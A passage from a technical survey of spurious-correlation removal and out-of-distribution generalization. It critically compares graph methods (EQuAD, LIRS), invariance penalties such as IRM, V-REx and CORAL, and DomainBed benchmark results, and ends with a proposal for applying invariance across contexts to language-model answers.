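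The definition that accompanies the published objective uses the score for the example's own label, as in the table. The objective can also be read as giving each class's term its own weight, because the weight has an index for the class as well as for the graph. With two labels and γ = 1, both terms would then have the coefficient s(1 − s). The penalty would pull every output towards 0.5 on any background, and no bins would need balancing. This would be ordinary label smoothing, whose targets contain no information about the background.

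### Weights for whole classifiers

EQuAD also weights the spurious classifiers whose scores it combines. Classifier k gets the weight

w_k = exp(−v_k/τ)/Σⱼ exp(−vⱼ/τ),

where v_k is its validation accuracy or a similar measure, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights differ. The *worse* classifier gets more weight, for the same reason that EQuAD selects classifiers with low validation scores. For two classifiers with accuracies of 55% and 65%, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48 at τ = 1, and 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01 the worse classifier gets almost all the weight.

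This step needs validation data in which the spurious relation has changed. SPMotif's validation set meets this requirement because the base does not predict the label there. So although EQuAD needs no environment labels, it does use information about the shift.

These weights helped only slightly. Yao and colleagues tested them on the EC50 drug data, where the task is to predict whether a molecule is active against a target. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one. On test molecules from new laboratory assays, the AUC was 79.4% with the weights, 78.0% with a plain average of the classifiers and 77.5% with a single classifier. On those with new scaffolds or sizes, the three versions differed by less than one percentage point, and on new scaffolds the plain average was slightly worse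 than a single classifier.

### Two losses under one name

Weights cannot help with examples that are missing from a training batch. EQuAD trains on batches of 32 graphs. If 10% of the graphs are exceptions to the spurious correlation, a batch contains about three on average. If only 1% are, 72% of batches contain none. Yao and colleagues attribute the penalty's difficulties on strongly biased data to batches dominated by typical graphs. Computing each step on the whole dataset would avoid the problem, but it takes too much memory for large datasets.

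They therefore propose an alternative, which drops the penalty and applies the weight to the ordinary label loss:

L = (1/N)·Σᵢ w(sᵢ)·CE(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where CE is the cross-entropy between the true label and the prediction. This is reweighting with an inferred nuisance, much like SCILL's weights. The theorem about symmetric bins does not apply to it, because nothing in the loss asks the network to match the spurious scores.

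Yao and colleagues used the penalty for SPMotif and the drug data, and the weighted label loss for the *two-piece graphs*, the synthetic graphs on which Chen, Bian and colleagues had tested GALA. An ablation compared the two losses on the two-piece graphs and the EC50 data. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the graphs and AUC for the drugs, with the standard deviation over three runs. The first number after "Graphs" is how strongly the invariant piece is related to the label, and the second is how strongly the spurious piece is.

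| Data | ERM | EQuAD, penalty | EQuAD, weighted label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs, 0.8 and 0.7 | 75.7 ± 1.6 | 82.0 ± 0.4 | 82.8 ± 0.7 |
| Graphs, 0.8 and 0.9 | 51.4 ± 1.2 | 54.4 ± 3.0 | 75.8 ± 0.5 |
| Graphs, 0.7 and 0.9 | 42.7 ± 3.8 | 44.7 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.4 |
| EC50, new assays | 67.4 ± 2.9 | 79.4 ± 0.7 | 79.1 ± 0.5 |
| EC50, new scaffolds | 65.0 ± 1.3 | 68.1 ± 0.5 | 67.4 ± 0.4 |
| EC50, new sizes | 65.1 ± 0.4 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 64.5 ± 1.1 |

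When the spurious piece was stronger, the penalty improved on ERM by only two or three points, while the weighted label loss improved on it by 24 and 29 points. EQuAD's most striking results therefore come from the weighted version, which the theorem does not cover. On the EC50 data with new assays, the weighted loss alone gave almost all of the gain. The penalty did slightly better than the weighted loss on the other two EC50 splits, and on new sizes the weighted loss was worse than ERM.

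EQuAD's lead over GALA on the two-piece graphs also depends on how each method handles imbalance. To make the comparison fair, Yao and colleagues ran both methods without GALA's resampling. GALA then scored 49.7% on the hardest version and EQuAD scored 72.0%. But the weighted label loss corrects the same imbalance as resampling, and Chen, Bian and colleagues had reported 72.5% for GALA on this version.

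### SPMotif with and without a spurious correlation

In SPMotif, the spurious correlation can be varied without changing the task, down to b = 1/3, where the correlation disappears. Yao and colleagues trained each method three times per setting, and ran EQuAD for 50 passes through the data without early stopping. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. CIGA looks for the part of a graph that examples with the same label share.

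| b | ERM | IRM | CIGA | EQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 53.4 ± 2.2 | 58.3 ± 2.6 | 72.9 ± 1.9 | 74.6 ± 1.2 |
| 0.40 | 62.2 ± 3.3 | 55.7 ± 6.4 | 68.0 ± 5.3 | 73.1 ± 1.6 |
| 0.60 | 55.2 ± 2.4 | 58.8 ± 2.0 | 67.3 ± 6.8 | 71.9 ± 1.9 |
| 0.90 | 49.4 ± 3.8 | 42.1 ± 4.1 | 58.9 ± 5.9 | 69.5 ± 2.1 |

EQuAD had the highest accuracy at every bias and the smallest spread in most rows. Its accuracy fell by 5 points between b = 0.33 and b = 0.90, compared with 14 for CIGA and 16 for IRM. Yao and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the method works however strong the spurious correlation is.

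But ERM's accuracy fell by only 4 points over the same range. EQuAD's advantage over ERM was 21 points at b = 0.33, where base and label were uncorrelated, and 20 points at b = 0.90. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than removing that correlation. At b = 0.33, ideal scores would be one third for every label, which would make the penalty ordinary label smoothing, and this may explain some of the gain. Differences in tuning may also contribute, or the test graphs may differ from the training graphs in some other way.

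When Yao and colleagues replaced infomax in the first step with GraphCL, a self-supervised method that compares randomly altered copies of a graph, accuracy on SPMotif changed little. At b = 0.90 it fell from 69.5% to 67.8%, which is within the spread of the runs, and the gaps at 0.40 and 0.60 were smaller. These results therefore provide little support for the theorem that singles out infomax as a way to learn spurious features. The choice mattered more on the EC50 data, where GraphCL lowered the AUC by 1.9 to 3.7 points.

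Across six drug datasets, including EC50, EQuAD had the best AUC on five. It beat ERM by 0.7 to 12.0 points, with a gain of less than two points on four of the six.

### When spurious scores cannot separate the backgrounds

LIRS starts from an objection to the scores themselves. Yao and colleagues consider a linear regression that predicts the label from two spurious features, exactly one of which is present in each example. In terms of the photographs, let a share p of camels and a share q of cows stand on grass, with the rest on sand, and let there be equally many of each animal. If "cow" is coded as 1 and "camel" as 0, the fitted scores for "cow" are

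grass: q/(p + q), and sand: (1 − q)/(2 − p − q).

These are the shares of cows on the two backgrounds. In the original table, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, they are 0.9 and 0.1. If p = q, both are one half, whether most animals stand on grass or on sand, so the scores cannot distinguish the two backgrounds.

Yao and colleagues regard this as a failure of the scores, but when p = q the background carries no information about the label. The scores do not show which background each picture has, and that can still matter if a network recognises animals less well on rare or new backgrounds. The motivation for LIRS is therefore broader than removing a correlation between background and label.

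Yao and colleagues cite GOOD-Motif, a dataset of graphs made of motifs attached to bases, as their practical case. When the graphs are split by size, each type of base occurs about equally often with every label. They also say that the earlier cross-entropy penalty fails when spurious correlations are similar across labels.

### Biased infomax

EQuAD's infomax objective favours the larger part of a graph, so it may learn invariant features when the invariant part is large. LIRS changes the sign of that part's contribution and maximises

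average over graphs of (1/|G|)·[Σ I(hᵢ; h_G) over nodes in G_s − Σ I(hᵢ; h_G) over nodes in G_c],

where hᵢ and h_G are again the representations of a node and of the whole graph, and G_s and G_c are the spurious and invariant parts.

The change removes the size condition from the earlier argument. For the molecule with 24 atoms in its scaffold and 5 in its functional group, switching one feature from describing the functional group to describing the scaffold had a guaranteed gain of −0.2 bits. Under the biased version, each atom in both parts adds at least 0.2 bits to the gain from the switch, so the guaranteed gain is 29 × 0.2 = 5.8 bits. The formal proof for LIRS instead assumes that some choice of signs for the nodes yields a purely spurious representation, then argues that the true division must be that choice.

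The objective requires knowing which nodes are invariant, which is what the method is supposed to find out. For real molecules, LIRS uses GSAT, which selects the part of a graph on which a prediction depends. LIRS then removes that part and treats its nodes as invariant if the predicted probability of the label falls by more than a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3. Otherwise, it uses ordinary infomax for that graph. Each node that GSAT misidentifies enters the objective with the wrong sign.

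On SPMotif, Yao and colleagues skipped this step and gave LIRS the true motif nodes. They probably did the same on GOOD-Motif, since they describe marking nodes with GSAT only for real-world data, and their running-time breakdown includes a marking step for a molecular dataset but not for GOOD-Motif.

### Clusters and their weights

LIRS then divides the graphs of each label into K clusters according to their spurious representations. A linear classifier learns to predict the cluster and returns calibrated probabilities, so that a graph near the boundary of two clusters gets a less certain target than one in the middle. Finally, a new network learns the label through one output head and the cluster probabilities through another. The added loss is

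L_inv = average over labels and their graphs of −w·Σⱼ sⱼ·log ŝⱼ,

where sⱼ is the target probability of cluster j and ŝⱼ is the network's prediction. Because the clusters are formed separately for each label, grass and sand can be different clusters for cows even if equally many camels stand on each.

The weight has the same formula as in EQuAD, but s is now the probability of the graph's own cluster. The weight therefore now favours examples that are hard to assign to a cluster, and these need not be the rare ones. Suppose the clustering separates the 450 cows on grass from the 50 on sand, and the classifier assigns each cow to the right cluster with 95% probability. Under this formula, all the cows get the same weight, so the larger cluster still has nine times the total weight of the smaller one. For the totals to be equal at γ = 1, the probability in the smaller cluster would have to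 be only 55%.

The main theorem for LIRS is that training yields a purely invariant representation for some suitable γ and K, but it gives no method for finding them. Its proof also assumes that appropriate reweighting has given the clusters equal influence, which is what the weights are meant to achieve. Yao and colleagues tried γ between 0.1 and 0.9 and K = 3, 5 or 10. SPMotif has three types of base, so K = 3 is a natural choice there, but the number of spurious patterns in real molecules is unknown.

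### Does LIRS learn more of the invariant features?

Yao and colleagues argue that removing spurious features preserves more of the invariant ones than searching for invariant features directly does. A label may have several sufficient causes, and a network that learns only one of them can still fit its training data.

They tested this on graphs that each contained three motifs. After removing two motifs from each correctly classified test graph, they measured how much the predicted probability of the label changed. It changed by an average of 0.15 to 0.16 for LIRS and 0.32 to 0.36 for IRMv1. The predictions of a network that relied on the base would also change little, so this alone does not show that LIRS had learned all the motifs. But LIRS also had the highest test accuracy at every correlation strength they tried, which makes that explanation less likely.

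Another test used two labels with two possible motifs each. Half of the training graphs contained both motifs for their label and half contained one, while every test graph contained only one. At b = 0.90, accuracy was 63.8 ± 4.2% for ERM, 69.8 ± 7.8% for EQuAD and 71.3 ± 2.1% for LIRS. LIRS led EQuAD by 1.1 to 1.5 points at all three biases, a small advantage given that LIRS had access to the true motif nodes.

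### GOOD-Motif

In GOOD-Motif, each graph has one of three labels, determined by its motif alone. One split tests models on base types absent from training, and the other on graphs of different sizes. The table gives the accuracies that Yao and colleagues report, in per cent, with standard deviations over four runs. AIA generates new training environments, and OOD-GCL learns its representation without labels.

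| Method | New bases | New sizes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7 ± 4.3 | 51.7 ± 2.9 |
| AIA | 73.6 ± 5.2 | 55.9 ± 8.0 |
| OOD-GCL | 56.5 ± 4.6 | 60.2 ± 8.5 |
| EQuAD | 67.1 ± 10.1 | 59.7 ± 3.7 |
| LIRS | 75.5 ± 2.2 | 75.0 ± 7.7 |

LIRS did best on both splits, beating the runner-up by 1.9 percentage points on new bases, which is less than the spread of the runs, and by a much more convincing 14.7 points on new sizes. Yao and colleagues report its lead over the second-best method as 12.51% on new bases and 25.50% on new sizes, but these figures are relative improvements over EQuAD, which was not second on either split.

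Whether EQuAD beats ERM on new bases depends on whose runs one compares. Yao and colleagues report EQuAD 1.6 points behind, but that difference means little when EQuAD's results had a standard deviation of 10. They also took the ERM figures from an earlier benchmark instead of training those models again. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% for EQuAD and 60.9% for ERM on new bases, and 55.1% and 46.6% on new sizes. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) gives the same EQuAD figures as the LIRS paper, but only 63.8% for ERM on new bases, which puts EQuAD ahead.

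For LIRS, Yao and colleagues chose models by validation performance and stopped training after 10 passes without improvement. GOOD-Motif's validation graphs also come from environments that are absent from training, so selecting models on them already favours those that cope with a shift. In an ablation on GOOD-Motif and a dataset of potential HIV drugs, accuracy fell when they replaced biased infomax with the ordinary version, and when they replaced the clusters within each label with ordinary scores. They describe the clusters as the more important of the two changes.

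Later methods have outperformed LIRS on new bases. The method in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, which favours parts of a graph that produce large representations, reached 82.5% on new bases and 73.2% on new sizes. PrunE, a method from *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) that removes links it classifies as spurious, reached 91.5% on new bases but only 66.5% on new sizes. PrunE has far fewer settings to tune than LIRS, which needs nearly 100 combinations of settings according to the same paper.

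*Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* attributes the contrast with LIRS to motif size. In the split by base, about half of each graph is spurious, so the motif is large and it is harder for LIRS to learn the spurious part first. In the split by size, the motif is a smaller share of the graph, which helps LIRS but leaves PrunE with more spurious links to remove. This explanation is plausible for ordinary infomax but conflicts with the theory of biased infomax, in which motif size should not matter.

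## Many objectives compared: penalty strength and benchmark results

Tuning matters as much for images as it does for graphs. A penalty that is too weak leaves the spurious feature in use, and one that is too strong removes the invariant feature as well. How wide the useful range is depends on the mathematical form of the penalty. Besides IRM, four objectives appear in many comparisons:

- V-REx penalises the variance of the risk across environments, so it favours predictors whose risk is the same everywhere.
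- CORAL penalises differences between environments in the covariances of the features. A fuller version also matches their means.
- Fishr computes the gradient of the loss for each example and penalises differences between environments in the variance of those gradients.
- Group DRO, the worst-group method described earlier, adds no penalty but gives more weight to whichever environment has the highest loss.

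### Equal risks can select the wrong input

Asking for the same risk in every environment may sound much like asking for one classifier that is optimal in every environment. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, shows that the two requirements can select opposite inputs. The example has the same structure as the two-variable regression of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. For the rule b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, the mean squared error is

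(b₁ + b₂ − 1)²·σ₁² + (b₂ − 1)²·σ_Y² + b₂²·σ₂²,

where σ₁² is the variance of X₁, σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in Y, and σ₂² is the variance of the noise in X₂.

In the earlier regression, σ₁² and σ_Y² both equal e², and σ₂² is 1. The error is then the same at e² = 10 and e² = 20 only if the first two brackets are both zero, which requires b₂ = 1 and b₁ = 0. With a strong enough penalty, V-REx therefore predicts Y from its effect, X₂, and gives no weight to its cause, X₁. This rule fails IRM's criterion because the best coefficient for X₂ alone differs between the environments.

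The table applies each objective to this regression. For V-REx, IRM and CORAL, it assumes that the model meets the requirement exactly.

| Objective | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Error at e² = 10 | Error at e² = 20 | Error at e² = 10 if X₂ is always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 18.8 |
| Group DRO | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 19.1 |
| V-REx | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
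| IRM | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| CORAL | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Group DRO fits the noisier environment. CORAL discards both inputs, as matching whole distributions did. Strengthening the V-REx penalty raises the weight on X₂ from its ERM value of 0.9375 towards 1, which moves the model further from the IRM solution.

Robey argues that equal risks can identify the causes of a label only if those causes predict it equally well in every environment. Even when the noise in Y is constant across environments, equal risks do not always identify the causes. If only the spread of X₁ changes, equal risks require b₁ + b₂ = 1. Minimising the other two terms of the risk then gives b₂ = σ_Y²/(σ_Y² + σ₂²), so X₂ always keeps some weight. This contradicts Robey's conclusion that the best such rule uses X₁ alone when Y has less noise than X₂.

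V-REx's solution can still be useful. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), where the example first appeared, points out that if the noise in Y keeps growing, the error of the rule based on X₁ grows without limit, while the error of the rule based on X₂ stays at 1. The better choice depends on whether new environments will make the label noisier or change how the label affects X₂.

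### Removing a feature or only shrinking it

Penalties also differ in what happens as they get stronger. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse this with mathematics that physicists use for phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a certain temperature. Their simplest model predicts a label from one feature X, using a product of two weights, wθ, as a two-layer network does. Apart from a constant, its training loss is

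−a·wθ + ½m·w²θ² + ½μ·(w² + θ²).

Here a is the average of feature times label, m is the average of X², and μ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. An invariance penalty of strength λ then adds one of two terms:

- a quadratic penalty adds ½λγ·w²
- a quartic penalty adds ½λγ·w²θ²

The number γ measures how sensitive the feature is to the environment.

The difference shows when the model barely uses the feature. If w and θ are both 0.01, then wθ and w² are both 0.0001, but w²θ² is only 0.00000001. A quadratic penalty can therefore cancel the benefit of starting to use the feature, while a quartic penalty is too small there to have any effect. With the quadratic penalty, the model stops using the feature once λ reaches the critical strength

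λ_c = (a²/μ − μ)/γ.

Below this strength, the feature's final weight in the prediction is (|a| − √(μ(μ + λγ)))/m. With the quartic penalty, the final weight is (|a| − μ)/(m + λγ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

Suppose μ = 0.1 and m = 1. A shortcut, meaning a spurious feature that helps in training, has a = 0.5 and γ = 2, so its critical strength is (2.5 − 0.1)/2 = 1.2. A stable feature with a = 0.4 and γ = 0.1 has a critical strength of (1.6 − 0.1)/0.1 = 15. Any quadratic penalty with strength between 1.2 and 15 removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature.

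Now suppose the environments are small, so sampling noise makes the stable feature look more variable than it is. If this raises the feature's γ from 0.1 to 1, its critical strength falls to 1.5 and the safe range almost disappears. The table gives the weights calculated from the formulas.

| λ | Quadratic: shortcut | Quadratic: stable | Quadratic: stable, with sampling noise | Quartic: shortcut | Quartic: stable |
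|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Even within the safe range, noise reduces the stable feature's weight, from 0.25 to 0.04 at λ = 1.2. The quartic penalty has no such threshold, but in this example the shortcut's weight stays above one fifteenth of the stable feature's weight, however strong the penalty.

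The shortcut's critical penalty strength also depends on weight decay. Reducing μ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it from 1.2 to about 12.5. Without weight decay there would be no critical strength, because the network could shrink w and enlarge θ by the same factor without changing its predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues had to rule out a similar rescaling when they designed IRM's penalty.

### Which objectives do which

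Whether a penalty is quadratic or quartic depends on what it compares. If a network multiplies a feature by w, the feature's mean is multiplied by w, so the squared difference between two environments' means is proportional to w². The variance is multiplied by w², so the squared difference between variances is proportional to w⁴. V-REx compares risks. If a model that ignores the feature has the same risk in every environment, then near zero the risks differ in proportion to wθ, and the V-REx penalty is proportional to w²θ².

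| Objective | Leading penalty term | Predicted effect of a stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Matching means, CORAL with means and covariances | Quadratic | Removes the feature at a finite strength |
| CORAL with covariances only, Fishr, V-REx | Quartic | Shrinks the feature gradually |
| IRM | Quartic, plus higher-order terms of both signs | Effect can reverse, with sudden drops |
| Group DRO | None, but changes the weights of the environments | Reduces the feature, then may level off above zero |
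| Adversarial domain training | Varies during training | Unstable, differs between runs |

IRM's odd behaviour comes from its penalty, which in this model is (β² · q − β · c)² for one environment, where β = wθ, c is the average of feature times label, and q is the average of the squared feature. The penalty is zero if the model ignores the feature (β = 0), but also if β = c/q, the best weight for that environment.

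For colour in the original coloured digits, c is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, and q is 1. If colour were the only input, the average penalty would be 0.005 at β = 0.69 but 0.016 at β = 0.36. A network that already relies on colour would have to pass through this higher penalty to stop relying on it, so strengthening the penalty can leave the network still dependent on colour. This example applies the formula of Wang, He and Cui and is not one of their experiments.

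Their first experiments used a single feature, and the measured thresholds closely matched the predicted ones. They then trained models on synthetic data with separate stable, spurious and pure-noise features. With 256 examples per environment, the penalties damaged the stable features at lower strengths than with 8,192. Penalties built from the true sensitivities preserved the stable features at every strength tested. Performance in new environments improved only when the stable features survived.

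The objectives also behaved as predicted. Matching means, with or without covariances, removed the shortcut at a finite penalty strength. V-REx, Fishr and covariance-only CORAL reduced it gradually. With IRM, the model's use of the shortcut did not fall monotonically as the penalty increased. With group DRO, it levelled off above zero, and with adversarial training, the results varied with the random seed. Small nonlinear networks showed the same broad patterns, but the changes occurred at different penalty strengths. A threshold calculated for the simple model therefore cannot replace tuning on a real network.

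A further experiment used two features that shift in opposite directions between environments, so each is unstable but their sum is stable. Penalties that treated the features separately removed this useful sum, while those that accounted for the cancellation kept it. The penalties that kept it used the true sensitivities of the synthetic data. None of the ordinary objectives consistently both removed the shortcut and kept the sum. Wang, He and Cui add that a few training environments are not enough to identify the true sensitivities without further assumptions.

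A feature's sensitivity also depends on what the penalty measures. For mean matching, γ reflects how far the feature's mean shifts, whether or not its relation to the label changes. If one environment has more cows, the animal's shape has a high γ. In the coloured digits, half of the digits are red in every environment, so colour's mean never shifts, although its relation to the label changes. Its γ is therefore zero, and mean matching cannot remove it at any penalty strength.

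### Networks that fit their training data

IRM's penalty can also vanish because the training loss is low, whether or not the model is invariant. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that if a model's total training loss is at most δ, the squared gradient that IRMv1 penalises is at most 2Lδ in every training environment. Here L bounds how fast this gradient can change as all predictions are scaled by a common factor.

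With L = 1 and a training loss of 0.01, for example, the penalty cannot exceed 0.02, whichever features the model uses. A large network can reach such a loss by using the background for typical pictures and memorising the exceptions. The penalty is then close to zero in training, although it may be large in a new environment. This is more likely when the training environments are similar, because the same spurious feature works well in all of them.

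Yoshida and Slavakis respond by extrapolating the penalty beyond the available environments. They compute the penalty for each environment and give extra weight to the largest value, offset by negative weights on the others if necessary. They report better results than existing versions of IRM on synthetic data and four image datasets.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) instead let the penalty strength depend on the current representation. One part of training raises the penalty while another learns features that reduce the total loss. This did better than a fixed penalty strength in most of their tests, but it does not make similar environments more diverse.

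### DomainBed and later evaluations

In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a test suite that compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets under the same tuning rules. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most of the gains reported until then came from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

In each DomainBed test, a model is trained on several domains and tested on one that was held out. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so one test uses the first three for training and measures accuracy on sketches. VLCS combines four photograph collections, OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles, and TerraIncognita contains the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the held-out domains, with models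 selected on data from the training domains. Robey's thesis reproduces these figures from DomainBed's published results.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 68.5 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 69.0 |
| Group DRO | 76.7 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 43.2 | 67.6 |
| Adversarial domain training | 78.6 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 68.7 |
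| CORAL | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 70.3 |

Only CORAL beat ERM on all four datasets, and by less than 2.5 points on each. IRM did slightly better than ERM on two and worse on the other two. On DomainNet, a larger collection with six styles, IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. Some of the smaller gaps mean little because the measurements are imprecise. For example, ERM's accuracy at one of the four TerraIncognita locations had an uncertainty of 4.4 points.

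*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) still takes its PACS baselines from DomainBed and runs only its own method. Reusing the old results saves computation, but it doesn't test whether the ranking of methods holds for newer networks.

Rankings can also change with the rule for selecting models. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) selected models on data from the test domain and tried 20 hyperparameter settings for each method. IRM and V-REx again did poorly on real images. CORAL did worse than ERM on TerraIncognita, where it had been slightly ahead in the table above, and also failed on the coloured digits. Fishr beat ERM on the challenging datasets and was competitive with the paper's proposed method.

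Researchers cannot use the test domain to select a model when that domain is unseen. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no rule based only on the training domains can always pick the most accurate model for an arbitrary new domain. Their proof considers two candidate models that disagree on one picture, and a new domain containing only that picture. Either model can be the right choice, depending on the picture's label.

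Liu and colleagues also measured how much selection matters, using 540 new training runs of ERM, IRM, V-REx, CORAL and group DRO on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. They saved 51 versions of the model from each run. The usual rule is to pick the version with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. They instead considered every version within half a point of that accuracy and picked the one with the most reliable probabilities.

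On OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, this changed the average accuracy in the new domain by only 0.2 points, which could be chance, but individual runs changed much more. Across all three datasets, 14% of runs lost at least one point, and 5% lost about three or more. Such changes are as large as many of the differences between algorithms in the DomainBed table, even though the algorithm and the training run stayed the same here.

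### Do the benchmarks contain harmful spurious features?

DomainBed shows that IRM rarely helps on these datasets, but it does not show whether IRM failed to remove a harmful feature or there was none to remove. In PACS, for example, picture style changes between domains, but a sketch need not indicate a particular label the way grass indicates a cow.

Li (2026) shows in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* how a mild test can hide a model's reliance on a spurious feature. The model has two binary inputs. In one setting, the invariant input has a correlation of 0.55 with the label in every environment, so it matches the label 77.5% of the time. The spurious input has a correlation of 0.80 in training, and a model trained with ERM follows it.

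If the spurious correlation falls to 0.70 at test time, the model is right 85% of the time and still beats the invariant rule, but if it falls to −0.30, the same trained model is right only 35% of the time. A benchmark with the milder shift would therefore rank ERM above a method that had found the invariant input.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* makes a similar argument. Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA have a few spurious features whose relation to the label changes strongly across groups or environments, which suits methods that compare them. The shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features at once, so the conditions for removing spurious features may not hold there. This argument is an interpretation of earlier results and does not include a measurement of how much harm spurious features do in each DomainBed dataset. It also allows for exceptions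 such as TerraIncognita, where backgrounds did contribute to the errors.

Invariance methods do not always help on datasets with strong spurious correlations either. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits, using a small amount of unlabelled data from the test domain. Some of the established methods did worse than ERM. According to the paper, methods that match feature distributions do poorly because they align backgrounds or colours instead of the features that determine the label. Its own method beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, but by only 6.6 on the coloured digits.

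Even on coloured digits, IRM's advantage over ERM can depend on the amount of training data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports one version of the task in which, with 500 training examples, IRM reached 72% accuracy in the new environment and ERM reached 69%. With 2,000 examples, IRM reached 91% and ERM 90%. Removing the colour by hand gave 82% with 500 examples and 93% with 2,000. For every method, the extra data raised accuracy by more than the gap between IRM and ERM.

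Results on broader benchmarks are inconclusive. WILDS contains ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, including data such as satellite images and tissue samples from different hospitals. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports that large performance gaps remain on WILDS, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* argues that most benchmarks for spurious correlations cover one narrow task with a few spurious features already known to the designers. Methods can therefore do well on them without being able to handle the unknown mixture of features in ordinary data.

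### From labels to language-model answers

Lopez-Paz, who helped create both IRM and DomainBed, gives two reasons why the evidence for IRM remained limited. A label carries only a few bits of information, so many mechanisms can explain the same labels. IRM's two-level optimisation problem is also hard to solve.

Lopez-Paz still defends the principle and suggests applying it to language models, whose long answers can show how they reached a conclusion. A classifier that outputs "waterbird" does not show whether it used the bird or the water, whereas a language model may write that it sees water but cannot identify the bird. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

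The proposed procedure treats the context of a question as the environment. The language model lists perspectives or irrelevant details that might change its answer, answers the question in each of these contexts, and then extracts what the answers have in common. For a patient's symptoms, the contexts might be the viewpoints of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. Self-consistency, an existing technique, samples several answers in the same context and takes a majority vote. The proposed procedure instead varies the context, and the model should decline to answer if the results have nothing in common. Developers could also train the model on the answers that hold across contexts.

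Lopez-Paz presents this as a sketch, without experiments. Choosing the contexts is as difficult as choosing IRM's environments. Too many contexts can have only an empty statement in common, while too few may share the same error. Contexts generated by one model are also not independent. If a false claim appears throughout its training text, the model may repeat it in every context, just as a spurious feature can look invariant across similar environments. Lopez-Paz suggests that detecting such errors requires other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments.
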